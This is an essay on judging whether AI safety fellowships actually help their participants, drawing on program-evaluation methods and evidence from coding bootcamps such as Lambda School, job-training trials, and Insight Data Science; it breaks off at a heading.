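# What bootcamps, accelerators and research internships in other fields teach AI safety fellowships

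## Telling what a program does from whom it selects

An AI safety fellowship is a selective program, lasting from a few weeks to a year, that prepares people for research or policy work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS's analysis of its own admissions. Staff want to know whether these programs work because mentors' time is scarce and a curriculum that adds nothing ought to change. Funders want to know because the same money could pay for salaries or research grants instead. Both usually have to rely on a placement rate, which is the share of a stated group of participants who hold a stated kind of job by a stated date. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reviewed more than 600 profiles from nine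 fellowships and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. A program could reach that rate by turning outsiders into researchers or by selecting people who were already on their way into the field. Coding bootcamps, startup accelerators and university research internships have the same difficulty, and economists have had longer to study them.

### Two outcomes for every applicant

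The standard approach gives every applicant two potential outcomes. Y(1) is her outcome if she attends, for example 1 if she works in AI safety two years later and 0 if she doesn't. Y(0) is her outcome if she doesn't attend. The treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is the difference the program makes to her. Nobody can observe it, because she either attends or doesn't, and we never see the other outcome, the counterfactual.

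An evaluator can only compare averages. Write D = 1 for people who attended and D = 0 for people who did not, and E for an average. Then:

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + ( E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] )

The left side is the observed gap between participants and everyone else. On the right, the first term is the average treatment effect on the participants. The term in brackets is the selection bias, the gap that would exist even if nobody had attended. It measures the selection effect, the part of alumni success that comes from whom the program admitted. The identity needs no assumptions because it comes from adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | D=1].

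*The Experimental Ideal*, a draft textbook chapter by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, illustrates selection bias with a US health survey from 2005. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), people who had spent a night in hospital in the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, and everyone else at 2.07. Sick people are more likely to go to hospital, so the gap doesn't show that hospitals make people ill. The selection bias hides any good the hospitals did. A selective fellowship has the opposite problem, because it looks for people who would do well anyway.

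In an invented example, a fellowship admits 100 of its 1,000 applicants. Two years later, 80 of the people it admitted and 270 of the 900 it rejected work in the field. The rejected group includes 100 near-miss applicants, who scored just below the admission line.

| Group (invented) | People | Later in the field | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All rejected | 900 | 270 | 30% |
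| of whom near misses | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| of whom the rest | 800 | 200 | 25% |

The program seems to raise the chance of entering the field by 50 percentage points when its alumni are compared with all rejected applicants, but by only 10 when they are compared with the near misses. If the near misses are a fair stand-in for what the admitted applicants would have done without the program, then 40 of the 50 points were selection bias, and 70 of the 80 successful alumni would have entered the field anyway. If the program cost $4 million, it spent $50,000 for each alumnus in the field, but $400,000 for each person it added. Even 10 points is probably an overestimate, because the near misses scored lower than the people admitted.

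### Finding a comparison group

Everything therefore hangs on estimating E[Y(0) | D=1], how participants would have fared without the program.

The easiest way to find out what a program did for its alumni is to ask them, but this works only if they can judge what would have happened without it. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, tested this ability using three US employment programs with randomized evaluations. They estimated how much each program had helped different kinds of participant, then checked whether those who gained more also said they had gained more. In two of the programs they found essentially no relationship. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest one, mostly among older participants, and they suspect that a better-worded question explains it. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a companion paper by the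 same researchers on one of the three programs, found that ratings were higher among people who had received more service, were doing better at the time, or had seen their situation improve more since before the program. A fellow who had a lot of attention from a mentor and now has a good job will tend to credit the fellowship, whether or not she would have had the job anyway. Smith and his co-authors think better questions might produce more accurate answers, but until someone shows that they do, alumni saying "I wouldn't be here without the program" is weak evidence of a treatment effect.

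In a matched comparison, the evaluator uses records rather than opinion to find non-participants who resemble the participants in age, degree, work history and so on, then compares the two groups. This method assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that among people with the same recorded traits, attendance does not help predict Y(0), the outcome without the program. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of participant has some counterpart outside the program.

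Economists have tested matching more thoroughly than almost any other method of this sort, thanks to a 1986 paper by Robert LaLonde. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews that paper and the research that followed it. LaLonde started with a job-training program that had assigned its places at random, which gave him a trustworthy estimate that training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. He then replaced the randomized control group with people from national surveys and applied the statistical adjustments of the day. Many of the resulting estimates were large and negative. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used matching on a subsample with a longer earnings history and got much closer to the randomized estimate, which was $1,794 for that subsample, and for a while the problem seemed solved.

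Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data with ten estimators, most of them modern. After they trimmed the groups to make them overlap, the methods produced largely similar estimates, which in Dehejia and Wahba's best-known sample also matched the randomized result. They then ran a placebo test, using the same methods to estimate the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The true effect is zero, but every method produced a large negative estimate. Either the groups could not be fairly compared without adjusting for 1975 earnings, or they differed in something the data did not record, such as perseverance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, the same modern methods failed to reproduce the randomized result. Imbens and Xu warn that the famous success with Dehejia and Wahba's sample may have given researchers false confidence.

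Matching seems hard to do well for fellowships, because the traits that matter most are probably research taste and determination to work on this particular problem, and few datasets record either. The problem is worse when reviewers are good at selecting. If two applicants have the same CV and only one got in, the most likely reason is something the reviewers saw that the CV did not show. Studies of undergraduate research programs have already run into this problem. The National Academies' *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students* (2017) found that most studies matched students on demographic traits, without making clear that the groups were alike in motivation.

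People who won a place and turned it down have at least passed the same selection. Using them as a comparison group assumes that their reasons for declining are unrelated to Y(0), which is hard to believe. Somebody who declines because a safety organization has just hired her would have done unusually well without the program, so including her makes the program look worse than it is. Including somebody who has lost interest in the field makes it look better. We can't know in advance which effect will be larger. Decliners are also usually few, and with only ten, each one moves the comparison by ten percentage points.

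Applicants who narrowly miss selection are more numerous. *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post built on collected rejection letters, starts from the fact that safety fellowships have far more applicants than places. The programs have generally not published comparisons with the people they reject. A simple comparison takes applicants who scored just above or just below the cutoff and compares the two groups' average outcomes. It assumes that a few points of score make no difference to Y(0), which is reasonable when scoring is noisy and the score band is narrow. The evaluator also has to follow everyone in the band, because tracking only those who apply again reintroduces selection bias.

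Regression discontinuity needs only a weaker assumption. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) lists three requirements: a score, a known cutoff, and a treatment that depends on which side of the cutoff a person falls. The evaluator fits the trend in outcomes on each side and measures the jump at the cutoff. Outcomes may rise with score, however steeply, provided that without the program they would have risen smoothly through the cutoff. In the invented fellowship, suppose the share later in the field climbs from 66% at the bottom of the band to 74% at the cutoff among the near misses, and starts at 78% among the admitted. The averages still differ by 10 points, but the jump at the cutoff is only 4 points.

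The design fails if someone can precisely control the score, which Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, call the most important threat to it. Applicants to a fellowship can hardly do that, but a reviewer who knows the cutoff can nudge a favourite over it, which puts someone just above the cutoff who differs from the people just below. Evaluators check for signs of this, such as a pile-up of scores above the cutoff or a jump there in something that predates the application, like earlier publications.

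The sharp design described so far assumes that everyone above the line attends and nobody below it does. Real admissions often don't follow this rule. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes how some applicants for the summer 2026 cohort moved forward through special pathways rather than on score alone. The design is then called fuzzy, because crossing the line raises the chance of attending, but not from 0 to 100%. Researchers can still estimate the effect of attending by dividing the jump in outcomes at the line by the jump in attendance. If 10% of people just below the line attend and 90% of those just above it do, a 4-point jump in outcomes implies an effect of 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points. This estimate applies to compliers, the people at the line who attend if they fall above it and not if they fall below. It also requires that crossing the line affects outcomes only through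 attendance, which isn't true if, for example, an applicant declines her place but lists the offer on her CV.

Both sharp and fuzzy designs estimate a local effect, because they compare outcomes at one score. The data include no rejected applicants with top scores, so they can't show how the best fellows would have done without the program. *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) points out that these designs reveal little about people away from the cutoff without further assumptions, and offers ways to bound the effect there under stated limits on how the counterfactual can vary. The local effect is close to what a funder needs when deciding whether to pay for ten more places, but it doesn't show whether the program helped its strongest fellows. They may have needed no help, or they may be the only ones able to make full use of a good mentor. Programs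 that have moved their cutoff between years, or whose mentors each set their own, can estimate the effect at several scores, which helps a little.

In an admission lottery, the program decides which applicants are good enough, then picks among them at random. Winners and losers are therefore alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. They have the same expected Y(0), so the selection bias in the identity averages out to zero.

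Lotteries can still mislead. Losers are harder to trace than winners, and the ones who answer emails may be the ones doing well. Some losers will find a place elsewhere, and the lottery then compares the program with the next-best program rather than with no program. If a fellowship exempts its favourites from the draw, the lottery can't measure its effect on them. The sample may also be too small. With 100 winners and 100 losers, 80% and 70% of whom end up in the field, the 95% confidence interval on the 10-point difference runs from about −2 to 22, so a single cohort of that size would not be enough to distinguish the invented fellowship from one that does nothing.

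### Skill, signal and speed

Even a perfect lottery measures a total. At least three different benefits can raise a placement rate, and they are worth different amounts.

Fellows may benefit because they learn something and do better work, or because employers and funders treat selection as evidence of quality, whatever happened afterwards. That signal is useful to an employer with no time to read 500 applications, but it comes from the admissions process, and a program could in principle provide it by publishing the list of people it selected without teaching them. Outside experts could help separate the two effects by grading the work of lottery winners and losers without knowing who attended.

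The third is faster entry, where people reach the same job sooner. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) shows how much of a placement effect can come from speed alone. It reports an experiment with a Swedish program that gave newly unemployed people extra meetings with a caseworker. After three or four months, unemployment was about three percentage points lower among those assigned to the program than among the others at the same offices. The gap then shrank, and after the tenth month it was no longer statistically significant. Participants had received no more job-search training than the others, but caseworkers had pointed them to suitable vacancies earlier. If the ten extra people in the invented fellowship would all have entered the field a year later anyway, the program added ten years of work rather than ten careers. Anyone who believes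 that the next few years matter most for AI safety may think that well worth the money, but the cost per career would still be the wrong figure to quote.

### Displacement

None of these comparisons, including lotteries, can detect displacement, which happens when a participant takes a job or grant that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. They all compare people inside the program with people outside it, which works only if the program doesn't affect the people outside. If participants take jobs from them, the gap in outcomes widens and the program looks better.

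Helping some people find work may only change who gets the jobs, a worry that Crépon, Duflo and colleagues compare to a costly game of musical chairs in their slides, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012). Their paper, *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), reports an experiment in 235 French labor markets. The researchers randomly set the share of eligible young graduates in each market who would be offered help finding a job, from none to all, and then randomly chose which graduates would get the offer. After eight months, those with help were more likely to have a stable job than those without. The gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who had received no help, especially where jobs were scarce. The net benefit was very small.

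The Swedish experiment had the same two-level design, with 36 employment offices running the program and 36 carrying on as before. Within the active offices, people assigned to the program were 3.4 percentage points more likely to leave unemployment in the first quarter than people who were not. Most evaluations would have made only that comparison. Compared with people at the inactive offices, those assigned to the program were 1.8 points more likely to leave unemployment, and those at the same offices who were not assigned were 1.5 points less likely. The average gain across everyone at the active offices was about a quarter of a point. A simulation by Cheung and colleagues suggests that extending the program to all newly unemployed people would cut the unemployment rate by about 0.2 points. In the journal version of the paper, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) conclude that the program's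 overall effect depends on how far firms respond by opening new vacancies.

Suppose the invented fellowship had drawn its 100 fellows by lottery from a pool of 200, with the same result: 80 winners and 70 losers in the field. Suppose also that employers had money for exactly 150 of these people with or without the program. Without it, each group would have filled 75 posts. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of 10 points, which correctly measures the winners' advantage over the losers, but the field would not have gained anyone. If organizations were leaving posts empty for want of good candidates, or if alumni started organizations and hired others, most of the 10 points could be real growth. Safety fellowships cannot easily use the French and Swedish method to find out, because their alumni compete in something close to one international job market, so there is no separate market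 without the program to compare against. The evidence would have to come from employers, who know whom they would have hired instead.

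## Coding bootcamps and their job-placement claims

A coding bootcamp is a short, intensive course that trains people for software jobs, usually in less than a year. *Bridging Skills and Employment* (Freund, Novella and Rosas, 2025) cites industry figures showing that more than 600 bootcamps operate worldwide and that about 66,000 people graduated from one in 2023, at an average cost of $14,000. Most students want a better job, so bootcamps advertise placement rates, as safety fellowships do. Schools that quote higher rates attract more students, and no regulator made them all calculate the rate in the same way. Their record shows that placement rates can be very inaccurate, even leaving aside what the students would have done without the course.

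### Lambda School's figures

Lambda School opened in 2017 as an online bootcamp with courses of six to nine months, and changed its name to BloomTech in 2022. In April 2024 the school and its chief executive, Austen Allred, settled a case with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) without admitting or denying its findings. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) compares the school's advertising with its private reports to investors. Between 2017 and 2019 the school advertised that 86% of its students found jobs within six months, and from 2019 it claimed at least 71%. In the private reports, which used more accurate methods, the rate was consistently closer to 50%. Among 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was around 30%. Allred also tweeted that one cohort had reached 100%, then acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student.

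A reporter for the news site Intelligencer traced the 86% to a single report on the school's first 71 graduates, which no independent auditor had checked. Sabrina Baez, formerly the school's director of career readiness, thought that 50% to 60% of those 71 had probably found jobs within six months. If she was right, the 86% was wrong even for those graduates. The school was still using the figure when it had 2,500 students. Asked why an investor memo had put the rate at 50%, Allred first said that the memo counted only graduates earning more than $50,000, but the website had made the same salary claim about the 86%. He then conceded that in some cohorts as few as half the graduates had found jobs.

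### Income share agreements

Most of the school's students paid through an income share agreement (ISA), a contract that defers tuition in exchange for a share of later earnings. A graduate who earned more than $50,000 a year in a related job owed the school 17% of her pre-tax income, including the first $50,000. She owed nothing for months when she earned less than the threshold. Her obligation ended after 24 monthly payments, $30,000 in total payments, or five years, whichever came first.

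A graduate earning $60,000 would pay $850 a month, for a total of $20,400. At $100,000, she would pay about $1,417 a month and reach the cap in the 22nd month. A raise from $49,000 to $51,000 would add $8,670 a year in payments, more than four times the raise. If she missed one payment, she would be in default and the full $30,000 cap would come due. Up-front tuition was $20,000 for most of this period, while graduates who completed their income-share agreements (ISAs) paid about $24,000 on average.

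The school told applicants, "We don't get paid until you do." The argument is attractive because a school paid from its graduates' salaries should lose money when it teaches badly. Students told Intelligencer that this was a key reason they trusted the school.

In practice the school sold many of the contracts to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each. The CFPB found that these early sales brought in far more than graduates' payments on the contracts the school kept. Suppose every graduate with a qualifying job eventually pays $24,000 and everyone else pays nothing. A contract is then worth $12,000 on average if half the students find such jobs, and $7,200 if 30% do. If placement falls from 50% to 30%, the school loses $4,800 on each contract it kept, but investors bear the loss on those it already sold for $10,000. Investors could pay less for the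 next batch, so the school still had an incentive to teach well, but it was slower and weaker. Allred told Intelligencer in early 2020 that the school no longer sold contracts and instead took advances backed by them.

Keeping the contracts would not have solved the problem, because the school could also make money by enrolling more students, even if it placed a smaller share of them. On the same assumptions, a class of 200 with 80% placement brings in $3.84 million, and a class of 1,000 with 30% placement brings in $7.2 million. Teaching online keeps the cost of the extra 800 students fairly low. According to the CFPB, the school acknowledged internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more students each month and placing fewer than half of them.

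ISAs have a deeper flaw, which would remain even in a small school that kept every contract. They pay the school for a student's outcome, whether or not the course caused it. A student who would have become a programmer anyway pays just as much as one who owes her career to the course, so the cheapest way to raise revenue is to recruit more students who would have succeeded without it. That wasn't BloomTech's main failing, since nearly half its students in 2020 had no degree or professional accreditation when they enrolled. But a funder who paid safety fellowships for each alumnus working in the field would create the same incentive.

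### One cohort, many placement rates

A school can advertise a placement rate far above the one it uses internally without inventing any jobs. Suppose 100 people enroll in a hypothetical bootcamp and 80 graduate. After 180 days, 36 of the graduates have full-time programming jobs at other companies, and 4 work full-time for the bootcamp as teaching assistants. Another 8 have part-time or short-term programming work, 8 have jobs in other fields, and 12 are still looking. Six aren't looking because of illness, family or further study, and 6 don't answer messages. Over the next 180 days, 6 of the 12 who were still looking find full-time programming jobs.

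In the table, each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Counting rule (invented cohort) | Jobs | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time programming jobs at other companies within 180 days, out of everyone enrolled | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| Leave out people who did not graduate | 36 | 80 | 45% |
| Add the bootcamp's own teaching assistants | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Add part-time and short-term programming work | 48 | 80 | 60% |
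| Leave out graduates who aren't looking or don't answer | 48 | 68 | 71% |
| Allow 360 days instead of 180 | 54 | 68 | 79% |
| Add jobs in other fields | 62 | 68 | 91% |

The same 100 people can give a placement rate anywhere from 36% to 91%, depending on how the school counts them. Some choices are reasonable, such as leaving out graduates who go on to a university degree, since they haven't failed to find a job. Leaving out people who don't reply is harder to defend, because graduates who found jobs are probably more likely to reply. Leaving out dropouts is worse, because a school can then raise its rate by failing weak students before they graduate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Coding bootcamps* reports that Jonathan Lau, who co-founded a bootcamp review site, accused schools of doing this.

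The same article gives the real example of Flatiron School in New York, one of the few bootcamps that had published an audited report at the time. Flatiron reported a 98% placement rate after 120 days, but this covered only the 205 students it classed as job-seeking, who made up 84% of the total. If nobody else found a job, the rate for the whole group was about 82%. Flatiron also counted the 120 days from the start of each student's job search, so a student who waited two months before applying had two extra months to be counted as placed.

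### The CIRR standard

Bootcamps, lenders and review sites tried to fix this by founding the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR), which gave its members the same counting rules. Campus Technology's *92 Percent of Coding Bootcamp Students Graduate On Time* reports that Skills Fund, a student-loan company, led the effort. Lenders have good reason to want to know which schools' students can repay their loans.

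CIRR's *Standard* sets out an earlier version of the rules. Under these, the school first excludes students who said before the course that they did not intend to start a new job in the field within 180 days of graduating, and those who lack permission to work in the country. It then lists every other graduate as "still seeking a job", and can change that only with evidence from the graduate, an employer, a recruiter or an employment-history service. A job counts only if it is paid and the graduate has accepted it. Full-time means at least 30 hours a week. Contracts of three to six months have their own category, as do part-time and freelance work. The school can list someone as unreachable only after trying to contact them at least four times by two different means.

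Some room for judgment remains. A job counts as in-field if there is a statement that it requires the skills taught, and if the school can't reach a graduate, a screenshot of a LinkedIn profile is enough to record a job of unknown length. Still, readers who have all the categories can recalculate the rate with whichever denominator they prefer. In the invented cohort, they would see the dropouts and the 4 teaching assistants.

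CIRR's first results covered students who attended in the first half of 2016. On average, 92% graduated on time, 80% found jobs in their field, and the starting salary was $70,412. If the 80% is a share of graduates, about 74% of those who started the courses found jobs in the field. Results varied between schools. Hackbright Academy reported on 78 students, all of whom graduated, with a median salary of $100,000. Code Fellows reported on 106, of whom 83% graduated, with a median salary of about $72,000.

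CIRR's current rules, described in *Join the standard in tech education transparency*, require a yearly independent audit. Auditors compare a school's figures with student records, surveys and confirmations from employers, which should expose invented jobs and students left out of the total used to calculate the placement rate. They also check what each student said about her career plans at enrollment, which prevents a school from later claiming that students who failed to find a job hadn't wanted one.

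But CIRR membership is voluntary, and auditors can check only schools that join. Lambda School's 86% figure came from an unaudited CIRR report, which Allred often cited when people questioned the number. Sheree Speakman, then CIRR's chief executive, told Intelligencer that the school had not gone through the standard audit and had not answered her messages about further reporting. Schools with poor results also have the least reason to join, so an average across members probably overstates the industry's results.

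Even a perfectly audited placement rate combines the effect of the teaching with the effect of selecting students. If a school places 80% of its students, but 75% of all its students would have found such jobs anyway, it adds 5 percentage points. If another school places 50%, but only 20% of all its students would have found such jobs anyway, it adds 30 points, yet an auditor would correctly report a lower placement rate for it. CIRR's records start at enrollment, after the school has chosen whom to admit, so a school can raise its audited rate just by rejecting applicants who might struggle.

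### What the trials found

Freund and colleagues found only nine evaluations of bootcamps and similar courses that used credible methods to estimate a treatment effect, and five of these covered bootcamps proper.

*Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak, 2021) describes one of the five, an admission lottery for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. The trial's registration (Aramburu, 2020) lists 803 eligible applicants. The researchers offered 402 of them a place on a part-time programming course, with a scholarship covering 60% to 80% of the cost, and offered the other 401 nothing. Of the women with an offer, 283 enrolled and 241 finished.

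Two to five months after the course, women with an offer scored higher on a coding test and were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have a job that involved coding. That is a 28% increase, which implies that about 24% of the control group had such a job. Aramburu and colleagues interpret the result as an improvement in job quality, because technology jobs offered more flexible hours and more satisfaction. Freund and colleagues report from the same trial that women with an offer were also 7.2 percentage points less likely to have any job, which Aramburu and colleagues don't mention in their abstract. There was no significant effect on earnings.

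The 6.7-point gain is the effect of being offered a place. Dividing it by the 70% who took up the offer gives a gain of about 9.6 points for the women who enrolled. Roughly a third of the control group enrolled in another coding bootcamp, so the gain over taking no bootcamp was probably larger. The fall in overall employment may have been temporary. Freund and colleagues suggest that graduates of such courses turn down other jobs while they hold out for technology jobs, but the follow-up ended too soon to show whether employment recovered.

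The other bootcamp studies are similarly mixed. In Peru, a lottery-based study of a 400-hour online course found an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of an entry-level technology job, but no average effect on formal employment. In Chile, a comparison of applicants on either side of an admission cutoff found a gain of about 8 points in formal employment within six months of starting the course, but in most of the country the gain had disappeared after a year. A small study in Haiti, which did not use a lottery, found a gain of 34 points. However, every graduate there also got an internship, and three-quarters of those with jobs were still at the company where they had interned, so the introduction to an employer seems to explain the gain at least as much as learning Python does.

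The longest follow-up comes from Per Scholas, a Bronx nonprofit that trains low-income adults for jobs such as computer repair and technical support. Its 15-week program is about as short as a coding bootcamp, though it isn't one. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports the results of its two trials. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, also funded the second trial's long-term follow-ups.

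The first trial randomly assigned 443 applicants to a program group or a control group. In the second year, the program group earned $19,343 on average and the control group $14,680. Over the full two years, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, because the program group earned less while training.

The second trial, part of the WorkAdvance project, assigned 700 applicants between 2011 and 2013. Over ten years the program group earned about $304,500 each and the control group $262,500, a gain of $42,000 from a program that cost $5,754 per person in 2013 dollars. In years 7 and 8 the program group earned over $5,000 a year more than the control group. The gap then shrank to about $2,500 in year 9 and $2,000 in year 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. The benefit may have faded, or the estimates may have become too noisy to detect it, since people's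 earnings spread out as they get older.

In the third year, 81% of the Per Scholas program group had a job, compared with 75% of the control group, so the program raised employment by 6 percentage points. From the fifth year on, its effect on employment was close to zero, but the program group continued to earn more for several years. A placement rate would have exaggerated the program's effect on employment in the third year and missed most of its later effect, which was to move people into better-paid jobs. Safety fellowships could miss a similar effect if they count two alumni equally as "working in AI safety" when one of them is doing far more valuable work than she would have done without the program.

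Per Scholas looks for people who can finish the training and succeed in the field, but unlike most competitive programs, it turns away applicants so qualified that they could easily find a job without it. In the terms of the previous section, it tries to select on Y(1) − Y(0) rather than on Y(1) alone. This lowers the placement rate it could advertise, because it gives up the easiest successes. A safety fellowship that did the same would have to reject some of its strongest applicants because they would do well anyway. That only makes sense if strong applicants gain less from a good mentor than weaker ones do, and nobody has shown this for research.

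Besides teaching classes, Per Scholas coaches trainees, prepares them for interviews and introduces them to employers, who also help design the curriculum. In WorkAdvance, coaches stayed in touch with people after they found work and helped them look for their next job. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomized evaluations of programs that combined screening, training and support of this kind, and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. In WorkAdvance, the gains came from getting people into higher-wage jobs in better-paying industries.

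WorkAdvance also tested the same model at three other organizations, which trained people for fields such as health care, manufacturing and environmental cleanup. MDRC, the research organization that evaluated the project, found no statistically significant effect on average earnings in 2017 and 2018 at any of the three. With only one successful site, it is hard to tell whether information technology was a better field to enter or Per Scholas was unusually good at running the program.

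Year Up is the best evidence that something similar can work in more than one place. This year-long program trains low-income people aged 18 to 24 for jobs in information technology and finance. After the classes, participants spend six months as interns with local employers and then get intensive help finding a job, according to *Still Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth*. Researchers ran a randomized trial with 2,544 people at eight urban sites as part of the federal Pathways for Advancing Careers and Education (PACE) project, according to Arnold Ventures' Social Programs That Work (2026). In *Benefits That Last*, Fein and Dastrup (2022) report that after seven years participants were earning $1,895 more per quarter than the control group, a gain of 28%, and estimate that society gained a net $2.46 for every dollar the program cost.

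People who apply to safety fellowships usually have better alternatives than the people in these trials, so a Dutch trial reviewed by Freund and colleagues is more relevant than its size might suggest. Make IT Work retrained people who already had at least a bachelor's degree, with six months of classes followed by a paid internship. Participants lost income during the training but afterwards earned about €500 a month more than the control group, and the gain lasted until the end of the three-year evaluation. The estimated return was only 2.5%, because people with degrees give up a decent salary while they study. A fellow who leaves a research job for several months similarly gives up income, which a placement rate doesn't measure.

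### Hiring since 2024

Most of this evidence comes from an earlier labor market. WorkAdvance enrolled its last trainees in 2013, and the course in Argentina and Colombia ended in 2019. By 2024, Girls Who Code, a nonprofit that teaches programming, was warning that its students could no longer rely on entry-level coding as a straightforward path into technology, according to Straight Arrow's *Do girls still code?*. BloomTech stopped offering ISAs that year. Bootcamps still took in more than $800 million worldwide from training in 2024. In December 2025, Freund and colleagues expected AI to change many junior programming tasks more than replace them, and thought bootcamps could update their courses faster than universities. None of the studies they reviewed tests that forecast.

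CIRR lengthened its reporting window for 2022–2023, letting schools count jobs found within either 180 or 360 days. CIRR's *Real Data From Schools Committed to Transparency* explains the change as a way to show more of the current state of technology hiring. Tracking graduates for longer makes sense when they need longer to find work. But a school's placement rate has not held steady if it reported 75% at 180 days in a good year and 75% at 360 days in a bad one.

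A bootcamp's placement rate falls when employers stop hiring, even if the teaching is just as good. A randomized comparison remains fair because the control group faces the same job market, though the training's effect may shrink when there are fewer jobs. Safety fellowships could have the opposite problem in a growing field, because new money for salaries would raise their placement rates even if the programs didn't improve.

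## Insight Data Science and employer-funded fellowships for PhDs

Insight Data Science, which began in 2012, was more like an AI safety fellowship than most coding bootcamps are. Its seven-week program helped people with doctorates, mostly scientists, move into data science, a young field that was short of staff. It rejected more than 90% of applicants and at one point advertised that 100% of its fellows found jobs. Employers funded it for most of its existence, so it also shows what they will pay a fellowship to do.

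Insight's founder, Jake Klamka, had trained as a physicist and needed several years to get into the technology industry. In *Transitioning from Academia to Data Science* (2019), an interview by Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed him, he recalls asking companies why they weren't hiring his academic friends. They told him that such candidates would probably be very good after a month or two of mentoring, but nobody had time to provide it, so they turned them down. Klamka offered to provide that mentoring. He says that pretty much all of the eight fellows in his first group got jobs, at companies such as Facebook, Square and LinkedIn. By early 2019 Insight was taking just over 300 fellows per session, three times a year, in groups of up to about 35.

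### The seven weeks

Insight fellows worked on projects instead of taking classes. In week 1 each fellow chose either their own idea or a problem from a company. Y Combinator offered each of its startups $25,000 in free consulting credit for such work. Its *Partnering with Insight Data Science* reports that 26 of the startups had worked with fellows in nine months.

In weeks 2 and 3 the fellows built the project, usually as a small website. One fellow, writing in *Yet Another PhD to Data Science Post (Part II)* (2015), collected the profiles of private tutors in New York to predict what each should charge. Similar tutors charged very different prices, so the fellow built a tool that showed the range instead. The fellow suspects that some companies lost interest because the tool involved no machine learning. Fellows mostly learned from each other. *A few words about my experience at Insight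 Data Science* describes how a 2017 fellow who had never collected web pages in bulk asked a colleague for help and had a working program within hours.

Employers visited throughout these weeks. In *5 Pros and 5 Cons of Insight Data Science Fellowship* (2019), a fellow from early 2019 counted about 40 one-hour company sessions. Alumni came in to advise on projects and run practice interviews.

Fellows spent week 4 condensing their project into a talk of about five minutes. In weeks 5 to 7 they gave it at the offices of roughly five to eight companies, which then called back the people they liked. Most interviews took place after the program formally ended, and Li (2019), in *A Summer Adventure in San Francisco as an Insight Data Science Fellow*, writes that Insight suggested fellows stay another eight weeks for them. By week 15, about half of Li's group had an offer.

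### Who paid, and for what

Fellows paid no tuition, but they had to support themselves. Silburt (2018), an astrophysicist who left a postdoc to attend, spent about $12,000 between leaving Penn State and starting work at Bloomberg. Insight's income came from companies, which paid when they hired a fellow, according to Goldberg's *Data in Search of Scientists*. An incoming fellow guessed in *The Insight Fellowship* (2015) that the fee was a percentage of salary, as it is for many recruiters, and concluded that Insight would look for people with an excellent chance of getting hired.

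The arithmetic supports that guess. Suppose the fee is $20,000 per hire. One applicant has a 95% chance of getting a job with the program and a 90% chance without it. Another has a 60% chance with it and a 10% chance without it. The program would earn an average of $19,000 from the first and $12,000 from the second, although it helps the second ten times as much. A fee per hire rewards the program for choosing applicants with a high Y(1), whatever their Y(0), a flaw it shares with income share agreements.

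Unlike students, employers buy repeatedly and find out within months whether the last fellow was any good. If they kept paying, they were probably getting something they couldn't get from online applications. Insight was selling them screening, with the fellows' projects as work samples. Its pitch to companies opened with the claim that the "top 8%" of more than 15,000 yearly applicants joined, and promised that its admissions process would save companies money and time.

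### Near-certain jobs for a few percent of applicants

Accounts of the admission rate vary. Li heard that it was about 3%. *The Insight Fellowship* gives 7%, based on a conversation with one of the directors. Klamka's figure of 300 fellows per session would come to about 900 a year, or 6% of 15,000 applications. The 3% may describe only the health program that Li attended, or it may be wrong.

Insight's reported placement rate also changed. In 2015 its website gave a rate of 100%. By 2020, Insight's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that 88% of fellows accepted a job in their chosen field within six months. The earlier figure seems to have had no deadline, and Insight's *Data Science Fellows Program* promised to work with every fellow until they landed a first data science role. Silburt met two people from earlier sessions who had needed six and eight months to find a job, and a rate with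 no deadline would include both. Goldberg reported that the "vast majority" found a placement within four months, but only among fellows who pursued a data-related job search.

Even if both numbers are exactly right, we can infer almost nothing from them about the treatment effect. Suppose Insight admits 30 of 1,000 applicants and 26 of the 30 have a data job six months later. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 would have found such a job by then without help. If Insight's selection were no better than random, about 6 of the 30 would have succeeded anyway, and the program added 20. If reviewers were good enough that 24 of the 30 came from those 200, the program added 2. An outsider would see 3% admitted and 87% placed in both cases. A low admission rate makes the problem worse, because the program needs to find only 30 people in 1,000 who would do well anyway. The numbers are even consistent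 with harm, since all 30 might have found jobs sooner by applying directly.

### Who got in

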